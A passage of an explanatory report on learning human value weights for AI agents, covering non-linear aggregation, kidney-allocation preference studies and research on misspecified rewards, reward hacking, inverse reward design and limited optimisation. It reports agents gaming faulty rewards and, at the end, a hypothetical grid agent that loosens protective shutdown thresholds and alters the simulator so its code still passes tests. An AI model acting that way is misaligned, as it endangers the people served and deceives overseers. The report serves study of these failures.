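A stochastic policy can balance the two values on average. If an agent chooses each extreme half the time, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both values. This works if people care about averages over many occasions, such as how a city divides its road repairs between two districts over several years. It doesn't help someone who wants every journey to be both fairly safe and fairly fast, because each journey is still extreme. Linear weights wouldn't favour this mixture either, because even at equal weights it only ties with the extremes.

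### Non-linear rules and their costs

A max-min rule, which judges a policy by its lowest score, selects the compromise directly. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas proposed a softer version, soft maximin, for risk-averse decisions in 2022. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of many such rules and outlines a way to learn any continuous, differentiable objective of this type. Reversing the sign of α in its formula for a soft maximum gives a soft minimum of the scores J₁, …, Jₘ:

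Σ Jᵢ exp(−αJᵢ) / Σ exp(−αJᵢ).

This is a weighted average that gives lower scores more weight, and α sets how much more. When α is 0, it is the ordinary average, so each extreme scores 0.5 and the compromise scores 0.45. When α is 1, each extreme scores about 0.27 and the compromise still scores 0.45. The compromise scores higher than the extremes for any α above about 0.2.

However, the formula has a serious flaw, because it can rank a dominated policy above the one that dominates it. When α is 5, a policy scoring (0.3, 0) gets 0.055 and one scoring (1, 0) gets 0.007. Raising the higher score reduces its weight in the average so much that the average falls. Another smooth minimum, −(1/α) log Σ exp(−αJᵢ), avoids this because it rises whenever any score rises.

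Non-linear rules also need a more fully specified grounding. Graded comparisons leave some constants undetermined, and these can change how a minimum ranks policies, though they don't affect the ranking by a weighted sum. If we add 0.6 to every score on the first value, the lowest scores of the three policies become 0, 0.6 and 0.45, so the rule selects the second extreme instead of the compromise. A designer who wants balance must therefore decide which levels of two different values count as equal.

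Planning becomes harder too. Suppose an agent's first step earns (1, 0), and its second can earn either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A max-min rule applied to the totals selects (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). If the first step had earned (0, 1), the rule would select (1, 0) instead. The agent therefore has to remember what it has already earned, which greatly increases the number of situations it must learn about. Taking the minimum at each step doesn't help, because the minimum here is 0 for both choices.

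Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that many criteria for limiting risk are non-linear and don't add up over time, so they are incompatible with methods that make local decisions this way. Linear scalarisation is compatible with these methods.

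### How people choose who should get a kidney

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on how people make trade-offs. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, estimated priorities among transplant patients from pairwise choices. They first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should take into account. From the three most common kinds of answer, they made eight patient profiles that combined age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people then each chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total.

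The researchers fitted two versions of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a patient's chance of being chosen is their score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores. One version gave each patient profile its own score. The other made the logarithm of the score a weighted sum of the three attributes.

| Patient | Separate score | Score from a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
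| 30, rare drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rare drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects an apparent printing error in the paper, which lists some of these scores beside the wrong profiles. In a weighted sum of logarithms, the score of a young heavy drinker with cancer must equal 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038, but the paper prints that score beside another patient.

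After this correction, both versions rank the patients identically, and their predicted probabilities differ by less than four percentage points for every pair. The separate scores contain some interaction between attributes. Heavy drinking divides a patient's score by about 6 to 10, depending on age and health, whereas the weighted sum divides it by 7.6 for everyone. Still, a weighted sum describes these pooled choices well.

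The design could not detect some of the most likely departures from linearity. It used only two ages, 30 and 70, so a threshold at 60 or diminishing returns would look the same as a straight line. Pooling the answers could also hide individuals who use very different rules.

Freedman and colleagues used the separate scores only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to equally many patients, because nobody had compared groups of different sizes, such as two patients with three. They also warned that although the top patient's score was over four times the next highest, this doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important. In simulations, the highest-ranked patients received kidneys nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made little difference, so errors in the weights matter less in an application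 that depends mainly on the ranking.

### Whether the same person gives the same answer

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the order of the patients and their features varied.

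In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 85.8% to 87.9% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent across all six pairs. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back on less than 2% of the repeated pairs. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

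This inconsistency is compatible with fixed weights. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that answers vary more when two options have similar totals, and Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern in the controversial pairs. However, pairs with nearly equal totals, where answers are least stable, are also the most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises researchers to consider how much answers are likely to vary before they let an algorithm choose the questions.

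Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, logistic models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 77.7%. For simulated people who always applied the same strict order of priorities, the session models agreed on 89.3%. The researchers conclude that real participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next.

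Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The simulated people made no random errors, so someone with fixed weights and ordinary noise would also have scored below 89.3%. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to one session each. The extra data made the models in the first comparison more reliable, so the five-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

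### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about similar decisions. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a patient's features non-linearly. For instance, a person might count age only above a certain point. Some participants awarded points for favourable attributes, which resembles a weighted sum, while others dropped features to simplify a decision. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgements.

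A sample of 20 people is too small to estimate how common each strategy is in the population, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. But the interviews could reveal thresholds that can't be detected when each attribute has only two levels. They also suggest that some changes in people's answers result from learning. If someone changes their view after reflection, averaging all their answers gives too much influence to the view they abandoned. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them.

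Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some priorities can't appear in pairwise choices. Their examples include proportionality and equal treatment, which concern how a rule treats many cases together. Suppose someone wants at least a fifth of kidneys to go to patients over 65. This doesn't determine who should get the kidney in any single pair, because that depends on who gets the others. The person might choose the younger patient every time, and a system would learn a rule that always puts older patients last. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't identify the most strongly interdependent priorities, even if the researcher knows that people may hold them. Asking people to compare the overall results of two policies would at least let them express such priorities.

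The paper also separates two reasons for failing to choose. A person may be indifferent between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. In the work on societies, the 0.5 code for indifference trains the model towards giving both options equal totals. If people used that answer when they were torn, the model would wrongly imply that one more stranger could decide the choice. Forcing a choice is no better, since the answer may be arbitrary. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Even a general "can't decide" with no reason given was useful.

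### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects more than linear weights. He argues that no fixed formal representation of human values is enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous AI system aligned as its circumstances change. His argument combines three claims:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to choose.
- Some values have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them all faithfully.
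- AI systems change the world in ways that alter what value words mean. "Transparency", for example, may mean clear explanations until a system can give clear explanations that don't match its actual processing.

Researchers have proposed a partial remedy for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Richer data on choices may contain conflicts that it can't resolve. Keeping objectives separate avoids forcing them onto one scale, but the agent must still select a policy from the Pareto front, using weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. The meaning of the objectives may also change after training.

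His first claim is right about what value weights can establish. A weight of 0.7 on speed describes a passenger's choices, but using it to drive the passenger's car requires a further premise, such as that passengers should decide these trade-offs for themselves. Designers can state and defend that premise. Spizzirri replies that assuming a utility function is itself a value judgement. That is true, and it is a reason to justify the assumption for each use, but it doesn't show that the assumption is always wrong.

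Spizzirri's second claim supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. If values have no common measure, people face the same difficulty whenever they act. Spizzirri accepts that the alternative he favours, an "open specification" that keeps changing through contact with human moral practice, must also make such choices. Its advantage is that it can make them case by case and revise them later. He rejects referring each decision to a human because this doesn't scale, but a system could refer only the close calls. Participants in the kidney study were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs, though how many decisions are easy in practice is an empirical question.

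The third claim is the hardest to answer with better weights. New data can update the weight on transparency, but they can't split transparency into two values unless someone changes the list. Spizzirri calls a system closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed. SVSL-P revises its objective during training but never its list of values, and both are fixed once training ends. Spizzirri also rejects regular retraining as a solution, since the system pursues a fixed target between updates.

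The evidence for Spizzirri's stronger conclusion is limited. He cites a 2025 study by Lynch and co-workers in which leading models behaved worse when they had tools and autonomy than in ordinary tests. The study supports concern about how training carries over to new settings, but it doesn't compare open and closed systems, so it can't show that a fixed specification was the cause. Spizzirri acknowledges that he hasn't proved every closed approach must fail, and that an open system could drift or be manipulated and would be at least as hard to verify. He also accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside monitoring, which could include a route planner.

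### Linear weights as an approximation

In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge the view in moral psychology that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements. They respond that an artificial agent still needs values to be explicit and computable in order to reason about them, even if this means simplifying them. Value weights suit this purpose because people can inspect and revise them.

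A linear model can also work because any smooth trade-off is almost linear over a small enough range. For the person who adds the logarithm of safety to 0.1 times speed, one unit of safety is worth about 3.3 units of speed when safety is near 3, and about 1.4 when it is near 7. The corresponding safety weights are about 0.77 and 0.59. Each weight describes the trade-off well near that safety level, so designers should record the range of options used to learn a set of weights. They can test whether the rate changes by asking about the same differences at different levels, as in the two journey choices.

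A designer can also put the non-linearity in the scores and keep the weights linear. With square roots of the scores and equal weights, the compromise policy from earlier has a total of about 0.67 and each extreme has 0.5, so the compromise now wins. The weights remain easy to inspect, but they apply to square roots of the original units. In a sequential problem, the transformation must apply to the total for the whole trajectory, so the agent must again keep track of what it has earned.

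In the conclusion of their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call for research on non-linear and context-dependent value systems. They suggest, among other options, selecting different value systems under identifiable conditions. A car could use one set of weights when any available journey scores below 3 on safety and another set otherwise, which would reproduce both journey choices. A society with four groups and three contexts would then need twelve sets of weights, each learned from its own comparisons. Someone must also decide where the boundaries between contexts lie, and a passenger whose safety threshold is 4 would still sometimes get the wrong journey.

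## What an agent does when it optimises distorted weights

The effect of an error in a learned reward depends on where the error is and which choices the agent faces. If every score is accurate and only the weights are wrong, the agent may still behave perfectly, or may go wrong only in a new environment. A wrong score is usually more dangerous, because an agent searching for high-scoring behaviour may find behaviour that scores well only because of the error.

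### Wrong weights that change nothing

Each policy is usually best for a whole range of weights. In the Firefighters example with a level-3 fire, unready equipment and poor knowledge, evacuation is the best next step for any professionalism weight below about 0.67. If a firefighter's true weight is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.6, the agent still evacuates, so the error does no harm. If the true weight is 0.65 and the estimate is 0.69, the error is smaller, but the agent contains the fire instead. This lowers the total from 0.61 to 0.59 by the firefighter's own weights. The loss is small because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold.

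We can put a limit on the loss. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the learned ones. Let J* be the scores of the policy that is best under w, and Ĵ the scores of the policy that is best under ŵ. The loss by the person's own standards is w · (J* − Ĵ). Since Ĵ has the highest total under ŵ, ŵ · (J* − Ĵ) can't be positive, so

w · (J* − Ĵ) ≤ (w − ŵ) · (J* − Ĵ).

The loss is therefore small if the weights are nearly right or if the two policies have similar scores. This holds only if the list of values is complete, the scores are accurate and the person uses a weighted sum.

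### Wrong weights in a new environment

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred the wrong weights for one traveller in Roadworld, but those weights produced the same routes as the true ones, partly because faster roads there also tend to use less fuel. A new road could be faster but use more fuel, and then the two sets of weights might produce different routes.

The following choice is a constructed example and not part of their experiment. Suppose that a new motorway, P, beats an existing road, Q, by 0.1 on efficiency, loses to it by 0.4 on sustainability and ties with it on comfort. With weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency, P's lead is:

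True weights (0, 0.33, 0.67): 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067

Learned weights (0.148, 0.405, 0.447): 0.447 × 0.1 − 0.148 × 0.4 = −0.0145

The traveller would take the motorway, but a car trained on the learned weights takes the old road, which is worse by 0.067 per trip by the traveller's standards. The traveller doesn't mind how much fuel the motorway uses, but the car takes the old road whenever the motorway's disadvantage on sustainability is more than about three times its advantage on efficiency.

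The 95% agreement between these two sets of weights is an average over the pairs in Roadworld's network. If most choices in another city resembled P and Q, the same weights could be wrong most of the time.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both wrong weights and wrong measures. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each one, and then scored the agents on a "true" reward they had also written. To see how capability affected the results, they mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

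They sorted the faults into three kinds. In a *misweighting*, the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* fault, it uses the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a *scope* fault, it measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind | Harm | Abrupt change |
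|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty on health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
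| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting replaces game score | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine faults were harmful, meaning that they lowered the true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Only one of the four misweightings was harmful, compared with three of the four ontological faults and the single scope fault.

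In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping them raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commuting time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

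In the epidemic task, the agent set the level of social distancing in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Larger networks tightened the rules early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But strict rules were unpopular when few infections were visible, and the agent's reward omitted this political cost, which the true reward included. Omitting it was equivalent to giving a weight of zero to a value that mattered.

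In the glucose task, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Agents with larger networks reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and calculated that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. The higher cost counts as harm only because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient who cared mainly about safety might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

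Rewarding the wrong concept can be harmless, as in the Atari game. The agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

Misweighting may be more harmful than the table suggests. The researchers' summary lists too little weight on smooth movement as harmless for an Atari agent, but when they trained the agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their summary also counts only one traffic misweighting as harmful. Yet in a set of agents they built to test detection methods, they labelled 7 of 10 agents from one misweighted traffic task and 9 of 12 from another as problematic. The labels compare agents with one another,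 which may explain some of the difference.

Most of the faulty rewards, including some that caused harm, were positively correlated with the true reward. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for those early in training. As with SVSL, agreement on a sample of behaviour didn't prevent failure, because training changes which behaviour occurs.

### Later experiments

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) retested the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks with a different standard of harm. It defines reward hacking as optimising a faulty reward that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary base policy, but earning less true reward than that policy does. All the tested rewards correlated with the true reward in this way, and optimising them still produced reward hacking. This standard is stricter than comparing large and small networks, because to count, an agent must do worse than the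 behaviour it was meant to improve.

A very small error in the reward can also keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal worth a large reward M through an intermediate state. After reaching the goal, it must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward wrongly gives M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent earns the highest average reward by staying there.

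A grounding can contain this kind of error if people give credit for useful preparation. The Firefighters scores reward preparing equipment, but they also give −1 for an action that has nothing left to accomplish, so the agent can't keep collecting the reward by repeating the preparation once the equipment is ready.

### When the objective omits a value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theoretical model of an agent that optimises a faulty objective without limit. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are too limited to provide as much of everything as the person wants. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes.

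Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and optimises only revenue and engagement. If these two rise together while the other two fall together, the system first reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), for a total of 20, the highest possible. It then continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Revenue and engagement rise throughout, so they don't show when the person's utility begins to fall.

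Their main theorem gives the conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually causes arbitrarily large harm. Loosely, any change to the world must become either impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough to cause such harm. If its lowest possible level is still tolerable, the harm is limited, as in the recommender example, where diversity and well-being fall only to zero.

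The condition holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as each attribute increases. The resources needed for each further increase must also never approach zero. A person with fixed linear weights can meet this condition if further increases require steadily more resources.

The theorem's guarantee fails when the weights are linear and values trade off at a constant rate. Suppose utility is 2a + b and a + b can't exceed 10. An agent that maximises only a gives up one unit of b for each extra unit of a, which raises utility by 1 each time. An agent that maximises only b lowers utility without limit. An incomplete objective is therefore not always harmful, but finding a harmless one requires knowing which values matter most.

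### When the objective is almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that pass a test of similarity to human values. They call an objective catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it always drives human value to its lowest possible level. Their theorems show when at least one catastrophic objective can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

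The paper's most pessimistic result, Theorem 5.1, concerns worlds whose states vary continuously. To pass the test, an agent's score must have only a low probability of differing from the human score by more than a small tolerance, over states drawn from some probability density. A catastrophic objective can pass however strict the tolerance and probability are. The proof constructs one by adding a very narrow spike to the human scores at the worst state, along with some other changes. The spike is too narrow to affect the test much, but it is the highest point, so an optimiser ends up at the worst state.

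The results for a finite number of states depend on whether people consider any states perfect. If they consider none perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass once the test permits an error on one state. Theorem 4.2 covers the case where some states are perfect and people give at least three different scores overall. A catastrophic objective must then misjudge every perfect state and at least one other. If 200 of 1,000 states are perfect, the test excludes all catastrophic objectives unless it allows errors on at least 20.1% of states.

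These tests don't closely match how a system learns value weights. They compare scores at states drawn at random, whereas the methods in this report compare whole trajectories, which often come from nearly optimal behaviour. Sampling differently would not avoid Theorem 5.1, which applies to any probability density. But the theorem's proof requires an objective flexible enough to contain a narrow spike. If the grounding is fixed and correct, changing the weights can't raise the score of one bad state alone. A neural network that learns the grounding can contain such a spike, so the theorem is more relevant to learned scores than to learned weights.

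Theorem 6.1, the closest to the problem of wrong weights, concerns an agent that values all the right attributes and wants more of each, but trades them off differently from people. Such an agent always ends up on the Pareto front, but it may choose the point there that people like least. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some trade-off between the two, it would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

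This theorem doesn't assume that anyone has sampled states or compared trajectories, so it allows trade-offs that a few comparisons would rule out. It also allows non-linear trade-offs, which can reach points on the front that no linear weights would select. Suppose people's utility is 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and the front is a quarter circle of radius 1. People's best total is about 2.24. The agent's choice gives them about 1.79, a loss of about 0.45. The theorem describes the worst point on the front, which gives them 1, a loss of about 1.24.

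An agent with the right attributes can be fully catastrophic only if some possible state of the world is neither better nor worse on all attributes than any other state. The paper describes this condition as "possible, but not terribly natural".

### Keeping uncertainty about the weights

An agent can protect against wrong weights by considering several sets that fit the evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies this idea to rewards that a designer writes by hand. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces there scores well on the true reward. If two sets of weights would lead to the same behaviour in that environment, the agent can't tell from the written reward which the designer meant.

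"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test map also contained lava. In one test, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. An agent that took the written reward literally entered the lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when no feature identified lava, although it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the three familiar kinds of terrain.

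Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent cautious, because maximising the average reward over many possible weights is the same as maximising the reward under the average weights. The Lavaland agent chose the path with the best result under the least favourable weights in its sample. Such an agent may also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and the method works poorly if none of the rewards the agent considers is close to the true one.

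The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, which can change the choice. Suppose the car in the motorway example considers only the true and learned weights from Roadworld. If it measures every option relative to Q, then Q scores 0 and P scores either 0.067 or −0.0145, so the car picks Q. If it measures relative to P, then P scores 0 and Q scores either −0.067 or 0.0145, so the car picks P. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points in Lavaland, and the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best. They expect further questions to the designer to be key. In the motorway example, the two sets of weights rank P and Q differently, so the car could ask the traveller about that pair.

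### Limiting optimisation

Another safeguard is to limit how far the agent pursues its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They first prove that an objective safe for a very capable agent may need a huge amount of information about what people want. The number of bits must be at least a term for how hard safe outcomes are to identify, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If the first term is 2.3 bits and the chance is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or at least 2.3 million yes-or-no answers, since each provides at most one bit.

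This theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other. Value weights depend on the opposite assumption, because a person's weight on comfort applies to every journey. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. According to the paper, the requirement would often remain very large. Neither version applies if a few accurate scores describe what people care about everywhere.

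Their third theorem shows that limited optimisation can help even when the objective contains little information. The agent maximises

λ × (expected reward) − (divergence from a safe starting policy),

where a smaller λ keeps it closer to that policy. Under a mild condition, there is some objective and some λ for which the agent does better than the starting policy. But the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

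*Correlated Proxies* offers a more practical version, suggesting that penalising changes in the states the agent visits works better than penalising changes in its actions, the usual method for language models. In the glucose task, for example, small changes to each insulin dose can add up to very different glucose levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the faulty reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. The strength is 0.87σ when r is 0.5 and still 0.44σ when r is 0.9. Setting the penalty this way requires an estimate of r, and therefore information about the true reward.

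Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from a top share of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose that one of 1,000 actions is harmful but has the highest score by mistake. A maximiser always takes it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% takes it once in 100 choices on average. However, the quantilizer also rarely takes the best action when the scores are right.

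These limits help less when the weights are wrong. With the learned Roadworld weights, a weakly optimising car that starts with no preference between P and Q would choose Q slightly more than half the time. That is better than always choosing Q, but the traveller would always choose P.

### Testing where values come apart

Testers can look for harmful weight errors by building environments where values that usually rise together come into conflict. For Roadworld, they could add roads like the motorway, then train a policy for each set of weights that fits the traveller's data. If the policies choose different roads, the traveller can say which is right. If they all choose the same roads, the remaining uncertainty about the weights doesn't matter in that environment.

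Because of the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues observed, passing such a test once isn't enough. Testers who saw a small network merge safely would have had little warning that a larger one would stop its cars on the ramp. Testers need to repeat the tests whenever the agent becomes more capable, even if its reward stays the same.

Automatic detection of problematic policies can help but isn't reliable. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. They measured how often each detector rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. On the epidemic task, the best detector scored 88.1% and the worst 45.2%. People still need to judge the results, because behaviour that differs from the trusted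 policy's isn't necessarily worse.

### Letting people revise the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how regular revision could prevent the harm in their model. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the best attributes to optimise at the start because they are low and take few resources to increase. Once all four attributes reach 5, trading one for another can't improve the total, so the person should stop the system. If the system continues past that point, diversity and well-being become the best attributes to increase.

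More generally, they prove that a person can guarantee improvement at each step by choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. Without the first condition, the system could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the system can also keep omitted attributes unchanged, repeated revision leads to the best possible state.

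These results require a person who can see the whole state of the world and knows how much each attribute matters. The system must also let that person change its objective. With real value weights, the people affected may notice a problem that the designer misses, so they need a way to report it and have the objective changed.

They also need to be able to change more than the weights. In the motorway example, lowering the weight on sustainability would fix the car's choice. In the traffic task, average speed was the only measure, so no change of weights would have freed the cars on the ramp. Someone would have had to replace average speed with commuting time. In the epidemic task, someone would have had to add political cost to the measures.

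Revising the reward can come too late if a single mistake does serious harm. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. People could correct the reward after noticing this, but by then the grid might have suffered a major blackout.
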